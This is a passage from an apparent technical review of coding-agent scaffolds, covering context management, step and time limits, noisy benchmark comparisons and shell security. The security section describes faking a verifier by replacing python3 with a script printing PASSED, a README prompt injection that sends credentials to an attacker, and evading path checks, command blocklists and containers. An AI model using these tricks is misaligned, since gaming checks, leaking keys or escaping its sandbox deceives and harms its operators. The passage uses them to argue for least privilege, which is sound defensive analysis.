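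The average gain at 128,000 tokens was 2.7 points, but Nemotron-3 550B gained more with the combined method, its pass rate rising from 59.8 to 65.8 percent. Mistral's rose by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

Managing the history makes a run more expensive when the run would otherwise fail early. With the smallest window, Nemotron-3 550B cost $0.26 per task without management and $1.45 with the combined method. But the managed runs were cheaper per solved task, at about $2.60 compared with about $4.10. Dropping outputs alone cost $2.57 per task, because the history kept growing back to nearly the full window. The combined method was the cheapest of the four at every window size, averaged over all models and both benchmarks.

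That ranking might change with cache discounts, because Fan and colleagues charged all input at one rate. The discount applies only to the part of a call that matches an earlier call from the beginning. When a scaffold replaces an old output with a stub, everything after the stub is charged at full price on the next call. Frequent small deletions could then cost more than an occasional summary.

### What happens when mini-SWE-agent runs out of room

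mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so a long run can outgrow the context window. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B with a window of 131,000 tokens, and 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 runs on the hard tasks ended because the conversation no longer fitted. Claude Code and OpenCode, which both summarise automatically, lost at most one run each this way.

Most of those 11 runs would probably have failed anyway. Between them, the other two scaffolds solved only three of the 11 tasks, and solving those three would have raised mini-SWE-agent's pass rate by 6.7 points. On the larger set of 447 tasks, 18 runs overflowed and the other scaffolds solved six of those tasks, which would have added 1.3 points. When Liu and Han reran the hard tasks, seven of the same 11 overflowed again. The overflows fall on hard tasks, probably because an agent that can't find the bug keeps adding to its history.

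Still, 6.7 points is a lot when the task set is this small. Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 7.0 points on the hard tasks in that run, and the lead disappeared when Liu and Han excluded tasks where either scaffold had overflowed the context window. The missing feature could lower scores more for a model with a short window or on a benchmark made up of long tasks.

The timing of compaction also affects token cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code compacted the conversation at a median of 168,000 tokens, and only 8 of its 45 runs reached that point. OpenCode's threshold was about 78,000 tokens, but none of its runs appear to have needed compaction. With the Qwen models, the researchers set Claude Code to compact at about the same point as OpenCode.

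### Limits on steps and tokens

A step limit caps the fastest-growing part of the cost. At mini-SWE-agent's growth rate with GLM-5.3-Flash, a run of 250 steps would send 20.5 million tokens and one of 300 steps would send 29.5 million, assuming all the steps fitted in the context window. Raising the limit by a fifth would therefore raise the largest possible cost by 44 percent.

Few runs reach the step limit. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps in all three scaffolds, and only three of about 3,400 runs in their first round failed by reaching the limit. The limit applies only to steps in the main conversation, so model calls made by a subagent (a separate conversation for part of the work) don't count toward it.

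Long runs are often failures. In the comparison by Dan and colleagues, which had no step limit, the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful run of the same model in the same scaffold. A limit could therefore save money on failed runs, but if it is too low, it also stops runs that would have succeeded and favours whichever scaffold uses the fewest tokens.

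Liu and Han illustrated this with finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set. The three scaffolds had pass rates within 0.2 points of one another. Liu and Han then counted a run as failed if it produced more than about 7,900 output tokens, the median across all three.

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median output per run (tokens) | 6,400 | 7,300 | 9,900 |
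| Pass rate without the limit | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Pass rate with the limit | 53.5% | 49.2% | 33.7% |

The scaffolds' order under the limit follows how much output each one uses. The researchers applied the limit after the runs had ended, so the agents could not adapt to it. An agent that knew its budget might have skipped some checks and submitted sooner.

### Command time limits

A short time limit on each command can add steps to a run. Dan and colleagues kept mini-SWE-agent's default of 30 seconds, half the limit in EvalScope, while Pi and OpenCode had no limit.

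Thirty seconds is too short for many builds and test suites. Testing, building and checking code took 30 to 58 percent of the running time for GLM-5.3 and 30 to 42 percent for Kimi K3, depending on the scaffold. Under mini-SWE-agent, agents spent part of their time waiting for background jobs.

The agent resends the history each time it checks on a background job. Based on the GLM-5.3-Flash figures, a call around step 90 in mini-SWE-agent contains about 59,000 tokens. Checking a slow test suite ten times then would add roughly 0.6 million input tokens, even if each check returned only a line or two. Running `sleep 25` before each check reduces the number of calls, but the agent can't wait longer than the time limit in one command.

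The 30-second limit may partly explain why Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi. It isn't decisive for every model, since GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds. Pi also has different tools and a different prompt, and Dan and colleagues did not test mini-SWE-agent with a longer limit, so the effect of the limit alone is unknown.

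## Whole scaffolds compared, and the noise between identical runs

Switching scaffolds usually changes the tools, prompt, history handling and limits at once. Several research groups have kept the model fixed and compared whole scaffolds, and their results conflict. Some report differences of more than 20 points, while others find that switching scaffolds changes about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one.

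### Differences of more than 20 points

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran six general-purpose scaffolds with eight models on 106 tasks, once per combination. Averaged over the models, NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4. Each average covers 848 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.8-point gap.

The score is not a pass rate, however. For each task, it is

$$\text{Score} = \text{Security} \times \text{Completion} \times \text{Process}$$

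Security is 0 if the agent broke an explicit rule and 1 otherwise. Completion measures the finished work, with automatic checks where possible. Process is the average of three ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the trajectory, for robustness, tool use and consistency. On completion alone, the gap between NanoBot and OpenClaw is still 21.6 points, so the ratings account for little of the overall gap. The mix of tasks is a bigger limitation here, since only 22 of the 106 involve software engineering and the rest include data analysis, office work and research.

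The current version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 bug fixes from 43 repositories. With the model GLM 5.1, pass rates ranged from 62.9 percent for GenericAgent to 73.1 percent for Hermes Agent. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the same two scaffolds solved 38.5 and 62.8 percent of the tasks, a gap of 24.3 points. Liu and Han cite the study for a 27.4-point spread between five scaffolds with one model, a figure that probably comes from an earlier version.

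Public leaderboards also show large gaps between scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, notes that GPT-5 scored 33.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6 percent with Codex CLI. The two scores come from separate submissions, so settings other than the scaffold may also differ.

### A 52-point difference from the adapter

OpenClaw was not built for SWE-bench, so it needs an adapter, a program that gives it the task and collects the patch. Zheng and colleagues compared a bare adapter with their full one, using GLM 5.1 with both. Averaged over three runs each, the pass rate was 19.3 percent with the bare adapter and 71.2 percent with the full one.

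Most of the difference came from patches that the grader could not use. With the bare adapter, 69.1 percent of patches did not apply to the repository, compared with less than 1.5 percent with the full adapter. About 62 percent of the bare adapter's patches that did apply passed. If all its patches had applied and passed at that rate, the bare adapter would have scored about 62 percent, and the gap would have been about 9 points instead of 52.

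The full adapter takes the patch from the repository, regardless of what the agent writes in its final message, and removes leftover files. It also gives every scaffold the same task prompt, container and time limit. The scaffolds still differ in their system prompts, tools and stopping rules.

Liu and Han argue from the earlier version's figures that scaffold comparisons partly measure how well each scaffold was connected to the benchmark. That is clearly true of the bare adapter, but it is a weaker objection to the current comparison, where all seven scaffolds use the same adapter protocol and their scores still differ by 10 points with GLM 5.1.

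### Running the same scaffold twice

Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Liu and Han cite *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), in which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified without changing it. The gap between a setup's highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the randomness setting at zero.

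Because of noise between runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold tends to grow with the number of scaffolds compared, even if they are all equally good. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, three identical scaffolds run once each would show a gap of about 2.5 points on average, and five would show about 3.5.

Liu and Han measured this noise by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks. They used Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with no network access beyond the model and a package mirror. Their first round covered five models in all three scaffolds, and a second added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified were solved in each run.

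| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

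None of the three scaffolds is consistently ahead. Their average scores over the seven models are within 1.5 points of one another. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three scaffolds solved 24 tasks each in the second.

Liu and Han also counted the tasks whose outcome changed between two runs. At the median, a rerun and a change of scaffold each changed 13 percent of outcomes on the hard tasks, and a change of model changed 26 percent. The agents' edits showed a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two runs edited exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, changes of scaffold 0.79 and changes of model 0.74.

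Equal rates of change do not prove that the scaffold has no effect, because they ignore direction. Six changed outcomes might be three gains and three losses, or six gains. Liu and Han therefore checked whether the same scaffold did better on the same task in both runs. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one scaffold of a pair solved the task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven. When they compared the two models in the same scaffold, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 such cases. Both samples are small, so either result could be chance.

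The larger set of 447 tasks gives tighter estimates. Averaged over four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90 percent interval −0.9 to +1.2). For individual models, the difference ranged from −1.8 to +2.0 points, so a small effect on one model is still possible. On the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 372, OpenCode 365 and mini-SWE-agent 364. Claude Code's lead was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and it is unlikely to exceed four points.

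Even on a set this large, a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### What 45 tasks can show

McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one scaffold solves and the other fails. At a 13 percent rate of disagreement, 45 tasks give about six. For $n$ disagreements of which the less successful scaffold wins $m$, the exact form of the test treats each one as a coin toss and gives

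$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

with a maximum of 1. For six disagreements, the possible results are:

| Split of the six tasks | Difference in pass rate | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 4 and 2 | 4.4 points | 0.69 |
| 5 and 1 | 8.9 points | 0.22 |
| 6 and 0 | 13.3 points | 0.031 |

Even if all six tasks on which the scaffolds disagree favour the same one, the result is barely significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With five disagreements, even a 5–0 split is not significant ($p = 0.063$).

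Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A comparison on 445 tasks, the number they could score in the larger set, would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. At the 14 percent disagreement rate they used for this calculation, 445 tasks give about 62 disagreements, and a split of 40 to 22, a difference of 4.0 points, is enough for significance. They cite a vendor's claim that its scaffold beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with the same model, which a single pair of runs on SWE-bench Verified could not reliably confirm.

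*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) has the same problem. Vats and Golev ran Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands with each of two models, once on each of 50 terminal tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the scaffolds solved between 48 and 50 percent. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38 percent and the other two 46 percent. That 8-point gap is four tasks, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 18 points. The exact counts are also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved tasks for four of the six combinations of scaffold and model. Those counts would make the largest gap 10 points.

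Vats and Golev did find a difference in how runs failed. By their classification, OpenHands finished with a wrong solution in 6 runs with one model and 8 with the other, while Goose and OpenCode never did. OpenCode ran out of time more often than Goose with both models. Some of these differences come from the limits on each scaffold. For example, OpenCode had no step limit, so a run that would have reached the step limit in another scaffold could continue until time ran out.

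### OpenCode behind on one model and ahead on another

Some differences are too large to dismiss as noise. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 447 tasks, OpenCode scored 7.9 points below Claude Code and 9.2 below mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han suspect the cause was OpenCode's 32,000-token limit on a single reply, which the model sometimes reached in the middle of its reasoning.

When a reply is cut off, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not, so the run ends. Cut-off replies ended 34 OpenCode runs, of which 33 failed and 32 left the repository unchanged. Replies were also cut off in 52 Claude Code runs, but only one ended for that reason.

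Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising OpenCode's cap to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. Successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports the explanation but could be chance ($p = 0.076$). They also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to continue. On 41 tasks where OpenCode had failed after a cut-off reply or without an edit, the pass rate was 63.4 percent with the prompt and 58.5 percent without it, a difference that could also be chance. The prompt was seldom needed because most of the new runs did not hit the cap.

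OpenCode had failed every one of these tasks the first time, yet 58.5 percent of the reruns passed with nothing changed. A developer who modified a scaffold and reran only the failures could mistake such run-to-run variation for an improvement.

The cap probably explains some, but perhaps not all, of OpenCode's deficit. When Liu and Han excluded tasks where either scaffold in a comparison had reached a limit or lost its run to a technical fault, the deficit shrank to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent.

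With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This 14-point lead is the largest of the 21 differences between scaffolds on those tasks, so it may overstate the true effect. On the other 447 tasks, the lead was only the 1.8 points mentioned above. Still, OpenCode's results relative to the other two scaffolds varied across the seven models more than chance would normally produce ($p = 0.013$ and $0.019$, without correction for multiple tests).

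The model's settings can matter too. When Liu and Han turned off extended reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its pass rate on the hard tasks fell by 11.1 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Only the loss in mini-SWE-agent was significant ($p = 0.04$).

### Different tasks, different winners

Four scaffolds appear in both Harness-Bench and Claw-SWE-Bench, and their order is very different.

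| Scaffold | Harness-Bench score, average of eight models | Claw-SWE-Bench, GLM 5.1 | Claw-SWE-Bench, Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBot | 76.2 | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| Hermes Agent | 71.2 | 73.1% | 62.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 61.4 | 69.7% | 58.3% |
| OpenClaw | 52.4 | 71.2% | 60.9% |

Of the four scaffolds, NanoBot ranks first on Harness-Bench and last on Claw-SWE-Bench. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is 23.8 points on Harness-Bench, but on Claw-SWE-Bench it is 4.4 points with GLM 5.1 and 10.3 with Qwen. The difference in tasks may not be the only reason, since the two studies also differ in models, scoring and how they connected the scaffolds. But the Harness-Bench gap is a poor guide to how these scaffolds compare at fixing bugs.

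The mix of tasks can affect results within a single study. Arjmandi compared vendors' own scaffolds with deepagents, which works with models from several companies, on 80 private tasks. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scaffold solved 55.6 percent and deepagents solved 54.4 percent (95 percent interval for the difference −4.4 to +6.9 points). With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents (−10.0 to +7.5).

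The small difference for Opus hides two large ones. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest tasks. The overall result is their weighted average:

$$\frac{61}{80} \times (-9.0) + \frac{19}{80} \times 23.7 \approx -1.2$$

With equal numbers of each kind of task, Anthropic's scaffold would have been about 7 points ahead. A test of whether the two kinds differ gave $p = 0.003$, but Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the difference. The pattern did not appear with GPT-5.5, which solved every contest task in both scaffolds.

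His selection of tasks also affects the averages. He drew the 80 tasks from a set of 256 and kept all 24 on which Opus in Anthropic's scaffold and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's had different outcomes. Those 24 make up 30 percent of the final set but 9 percent of the larger one, so the results may not carry over to ordinary work.

Liu and Han tested the scaffolds on two other kinds of work, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, their intervals rule out a difference of more than two points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

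### Are weaker models more sensitive?

A strong model might make up for a poor scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Harness-Bench found weaker models more sensitive to the scaffold. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, and the results seem consistent with this.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst (points) | Hard tasks solved, of 51 |
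|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 43, 44, 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 29, 21, 32 |

Inkling, the weakest of the three models, has by far the largest gap between OpenCode and Pi. The gap isn't due to chance: OpenCode solved 66 tasks that Pi failed, while Pi solved 18 that OpenCode failed. On the hard tasks alone, the gap is almost 22 points. Kimi's 1.7-point gap is much less certain, because $p = 0.03$ without correcting for the study's nine comparisons, and some of Kimi's failures in Pi came from the mismatch in Node versions.

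Part of the contrast between models is a ceiling effect, because a model that solves 97 percent of tasks has little room to vary. Kimi and Inkling look more alike when we count failures, since both failed nearly twice as many tasks in Pi as in OpenCode. Kimi failed about 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode, and Inkling failed about 102 in Pi and 54 in OpenCode. But GLM-5.3 failed about the same number in both.

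Dan and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the variance in whether a run solved its task.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Combination of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Remainder | 65.0% |

A small share of variance can reflect a meaningful difference in scores. Averaged over the three models, OpenCode solved 95.2 percent of tasks and Pi 92.2 percent, and this three-point difference accounts for most of the scaffold's 0.29 percent share. The model's share is only 2.65 percent, even though Kimi's average is 8.5 points higher than Inkling's.

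The remainder includes more than noise between reruns. Each combination had only one counted attempt per task, so the calculation cannot separate bad luck from a scaffold that is consistently worse at a particular task.

Outside coding, stronger models can also be sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) compared four scaffolds on long office-style tasks across languages. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92.3 percent of the tasks in Claude Code but only 69.8 percent in Codex, a gap of 22.5 points. The gap was 12.7 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and at most 0.9 for GLM-5.1.

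GLM-5.1's small gap also depends on which scaffolds were compared. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw appear in both PolyWorkBench and Claw-SWE-Bench, and their scores with this model differed by only 0.7 and 1.9 points, respectively. The 10-point gap on Claw-SWE-Bench comes from GenericAgent, which is not one of the four scaffolds on PolyWorkBench.

A model's training might predict its sensitivity to the scaffold better than its strength does. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's trajectories lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Models without that fine-tuning varied much less. Opus's results on PolyWorkBench would fit this explanation if Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code. But Claude Opus 5.5 solved no more of the hard SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds, and Opus 4.8 had no overall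 advantage in Anthropic's scaffold on Arjmandi's tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also had no clear advantage in DeepSeek's own scaffold, where it solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the others.

The largest gaps between general-purpose scaffolds are still hard to explain. Liu and Han's reruns cover three scaffolds that people already use for programming, but OpenClaw and NanoBot serve a much wider range of purposes. Nobody has yet shown which parts of them cause the 23.8-point gap on Harness-Bench.

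### The case for disclosure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask researchers to name the scaffold whenever they compare agents (*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, 2026, a position paper cited by Liu and Han). Yao and colleagues also want scores reported for each combination of model and scaffold, as do Vats and Golev.

The request is reasonable even if scaffolds make little difference on average, because the average hides cases like OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank. Liu and Han cite a study in which one model coped best with reworded tasks under mini-SWE-agent and a different model did under OpenCode.

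A scaffold's name may not be enough to identify the setup that produced a score. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, and the download fails without network access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance for their main results. In an earlier set of runs without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks, though that gap is within the noise for 45 tasks. The version, the adapter and the limits on time and output can also affect the score.

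Liu and Han also want researchers to report a rerun with every difference between scaffolds. Running each scaffold a second time doubles the number of runs, but without the reruns, the five-task lead with HY4-Preview would have looked like an advantage for mini-SWE-agent.

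## What an agent with a shell has the authority to do

A scaffold that offers a shell gives the agent the authority of the account and machine the shell runs on. The model writes the commands, but the operating system allows or refuses them based on the account. If an agent runs `rm repro.py`, the system checks whether that account may delete files in that directory. The check doesn't depend on whether a language model wrote the command or on what the prompt asked for. A prompt that asks only for a fix to a login form therefore sets the agent's permission without changing its authority.

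### The parts of that authority

A few ordinary Linux commands show most of what a shell can reach:

```bash
id                                # the account
find / -writable -type f          # files it can change
git log --all --oneline           # the repository's history
curl -I https://example.com       # whether the network is open
env                               # variables, which may hold keys
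ps aux                            # other running programs
nproc; free -h; df -h             # processors, memory, disk space
```

On a laptop, the agent's shell usually runs under the developer's own account. In a container it often runs as root, the administrator account, because Docker uses root unless the container's image names another user. Root can change nearly everything inside the container. It normally has no control over the host computer unless whoever started the container gave the container extra privileges or connected it to the host's folders.

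An agent with a shell can usually write to far more than the project's files. For example, Dan and colleagues fooled SWE-Bench Pro's original verifier with a scripted agent that replaced the program `python3` with a script that prints `PASSED`. On a laptop, an agent may also be able to change the scaffold's settings. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) treats an agent as having already escaped control if it can rewrite its own policy files.

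A Git repository normally keeps every committed version of every file, so an agent can read a deleted file from the history. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), a paper on hiding part of a research program from a coding agent, points out that Git can also print a protected file under a path that no blocking rule covers. On a benchmark, the history may contain the later commit that fixed the bug, so Dan and colleagues removed those commits from the V2 containers.

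With open network access, a command can download packages, read public pages and send data to any server. It may also reach services on the local network that have no password because outsiders can't normally connect to them.

Stored credentials extend the agent's authority to other computers. Many programs receive passwords and API keys as environment variables, and a program normally passes a copy of its variables to every program it starts. Python's `subprocess.run` does this by default. When mini-SWE-agent runs commands directly on a laptop, they can therefore read any key in the scaffold's environment, often including the one that model calls are billed to. `docker exec` doesn't pass on the host's variables, but the container may have its own. Other credentials, such as SSH keys and saved logins, are stored in files.

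Processes under one account can normally stop one another. An agent that runs `pkill -f python` to end a stuck test on a laptop would probably also end mini-SWE-agent, which is a Python program. A container normally hides the host's processes, but if the container has access to Docker's control socket, a command run inside it can start a second container with the host's files attached, which amounts to control of the host.

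A shell also lets an agent use time and computing power. In the V2 runs with mini-SWE-agent, Dan and colleagues set no limit on steps or cost, so the agent could take as many steps and use as much money as fit into about 50 minutes. The Claude Code runs cost $2.90 per task on average. A background job on a laptop may keep running after the agent submits, but a job in a container ends when the container stops.

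### Least privilege and ambient authority

Security engineers follow a standard rule called least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it in 1975 as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The rule mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

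To fix Django's login form, an agent has to read and edit one repository and run Python. It doesn't need the developer's SSH keys or other projects. If the dependencies are already installed, it doesn't need the network either, except to reach the model.

An ordinary shell can't easily be this selective because its authority is ambient. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In the paper's example, Unix file permissions, a program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open or stay shut depending on who is there.

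Miller and colleagues prefer capability systems, in which a program must hold a reference to each resource it uses, and the reference both names the resource and grants access to it. A test runner could then receive a reference to only the Django repository. Under Unix accounts, it gets the same authority as every other program the developer starts. Separate accounts for particular programs help, but Miller and colleagues note that they still don't give each run its own set of privileges.

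Ambient authority also creates the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone manipulates a program into misusing authority it holds for another purpose. The classic case is a compiler that has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the billing data.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes a coding agent as serving two masters, the person who installed it and whatever outside document or tool description it read last. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which every program works as designed. An attacker adds shell commands to a README file and presents them as a normal part of analysing the code. The agent runs the commands, which inherit the credentials in its environment and send them to the attacker in web requests.

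Better detection of malicious instructions would help, but legitimate software documentation is also full of commands. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority, since a model can be wrong or manipulated. It recommends basing permissions on the task, so that an agent sent to fix a failing test can't also change the pipeline that builds and releases the software.

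### What adding or removing a tool changes

Removing tools might look like an easy way to apply least privilege. Once the agent has a shell, however, it often achieves nothing.

Suppose a scaffold offers bash and a file editor, and both run in the same container under the same account. The editor opens a file, changes it and saves it. A command can do the same with `sed` or a few lines of Python. If $S$ is the set of effects the agent can bring about through the shell and $T$ the set it can bring about through the editor, then

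$$T \subseteq S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S \cup T = S$$

The agent has the same authority with the editor as without it.

This also applies to actions with larger consequences. mini-SWE-agent has no tool for opening pull requests, and Lieret and Jimenez advise users who want a pull request to let the model work out how to open it from the shell. The model can do this only if it has network access and a saved login for the code host. A company that wants to prevent it has to withhold the network access or the login, because there is no tool to remove.

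A tool that runs outside the container can add to an agent's authority. For example, a model provider's web search runs on the provider's servers and uses the provider's network connection, so it still works when the container's network is closed. Dan and colleagues therefore closed the network and also turned off the web tools in Claude Code and the hosted search in Codex.

Fan and colleagues compared a set of eight tools with bash alone. Six of the seven specialised tools read, search or change files, which bash can also do. Without them, Mistral-Medium-3.5 solved many fewer tasks but had the same authority over files. The seventh, `web_fetch`, adds authority only if it has wider network access than the container.

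Fan and colleagues left out a web search tool because a search could turn up the published fix for a SWE-bench task. This makes the fix less convenient to find, but an agent with a shell can still query a search engine with `curl` unless the container's network is closed.

Tools still influence what an agent is likely to do. A model that is poor at bash may never find a command to replace a missing tool, and a model with a search tool will probably search more. Specialised tools also make a run easier to follow. Fan and colleagues' scaffold records which files the agent changes with the file tools but not which files it changes through bash, so removing the file tools makes the record less complete without reducing the agent's authority.

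Removing the shell and keeping the specialised tools reduces an agent's authority, provided that none of the remaining tools can run code the agent has written. For example, an agent that can edit files and run the project's tests can write a test that starts any program in the container, which gives it most of the authority of a shell.

### Exceptions

The argument applies when the tool and the shell run under the same account, with the same limits and installed programs. Real scaffolds don't always meet these conditions.

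Removing a tool reduces an agent's authority if the tool can do something the shell can't. For example, the tool may run as root while the shell runs under a restricted account, or it may hold login credentials that no shell command can read. A sandbox can also create this difference. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* cites a vendor whose sandbox restricts shell commands but leaves the built-in file tools to separate permission rules, so the file-reading tool could still open a file that the sandbox hides from every command.

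The scaffold may also keep data outside the container. For example, the planning tool in Fan and colleagues' scaffold changes a list in the scaffold's memory, which no command in the container can edit. The tool therefore gives the agent some authority that the shell doesn't, but that authority is harmless.

**Time limits.** An agent can get around a time limit on each shell command by running long jobs in the background, as agents did under mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit. Such a limit therefore mostly makes the work slower and more expensive, though a tool without one could in principle do work that the shell can't. A limit on the whole run is harder to get around because it also stops the background jobs.

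A shell can start only the programs that exist in the container. A scaffold may add its own, as Pi and OpenCode do with Node, so removing either scaffold would also remove Node. If the network were open, the agent could download Node itself. Otherwise, it would have to write a substitute, which is realistic for a small search program but not for Node.

### Path checks on file tools and on commands

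Some scaffolds try to keep an agent inside the project folder by checking the path of every file it asks for. Fan and colleagues' scaffold checks each request in three stages. It first works out where the path leads, following any symbolic links (files that point to another location), and rejects any path outside the project. It then requires the agent to have read a file before changing it. Finally, a permission layer allows the action, refuses it or asks for approval.

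Bash gets much weaker treatment, according to the descriptions the model receives.

| | File tools | Bash |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Every path must be inside the project | Only the starting directory must be |
| Changing an existing file | Requires a full read first | No such check |
| Sensitive files such as `.env` | Reading one needs approval | No such rule |
| Refused outright | Paths outside the project | Six kinds of command, including `rm -rf`, `sudo` and `git push` |
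| Runs without approval | Ordinary reads and searches | Thirteen commands, including `cat`, `ls` and `git diff` |
| Record of changed files | Yes | No |

All other commands need approval. The bash description lists the possible side effects as "anything the command does", and its examples include network calls and package installations.

The reason for the difference is that a file tool receives the path as a separate argument, so the scaffold can check it before anything happens. A command is a program, and its text may not contain the path at all:

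```bash
cat ../notes.txt
cd .. && cat notes.txt
python -c "print(open('.' + './no' + 'tes.txt').read())"
python build.py
```

All four can print the same file outside the project. A simple check would catch the first, but it would have to track `cd` to catch the second. The third assembles the path while it runs, and the fourth opens whatever `build.py` opens, which may depend on another file or on the time of day. A scaffold could add rules for many such cases, but no checker can predict for every program which files it will open, for the same reason that none can predict whether every program will eventually stop.

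Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness. The scaffold blocks `rm -rf build`, but `find build -delete` has the same effect and isn't on the list. The second command would go to the approval step, so the shell's limits depend largely on what that step allows.

Nobody is present during a benchmark run to answer approval requests. Test runners such as `pytest` are on neither the list of approved commands nor the list of refused ones, yet the agents in this study ran tests, so some automatic rule must have approved those commands. If the rule approved everything that reached it, the only real restrictions on bash were the six refused kinds of command and its starting directory. The list of approved commands may also be a problem. It includes `cat`, so `cat .env` would apparently avoid the approval that `read_file` needs for the same file.

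Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on what a program may do rather than on what it may not. Someone soon notices when a list of permitted actions leaves out a useful one, but an omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished protection from features that only prevent mistakes. Refusing `rm -rf` is a sensible way to prevent a mistake, since a careless agent is likely to type that, but it does little against an agent looking for another way to delete the folder.

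The principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The operating system can do this for files because it handles each request when the program makes it, and by then the path is known. Restrictions that hold for any command therefore have to come from the account, the container or the network.

### One agent in four settings

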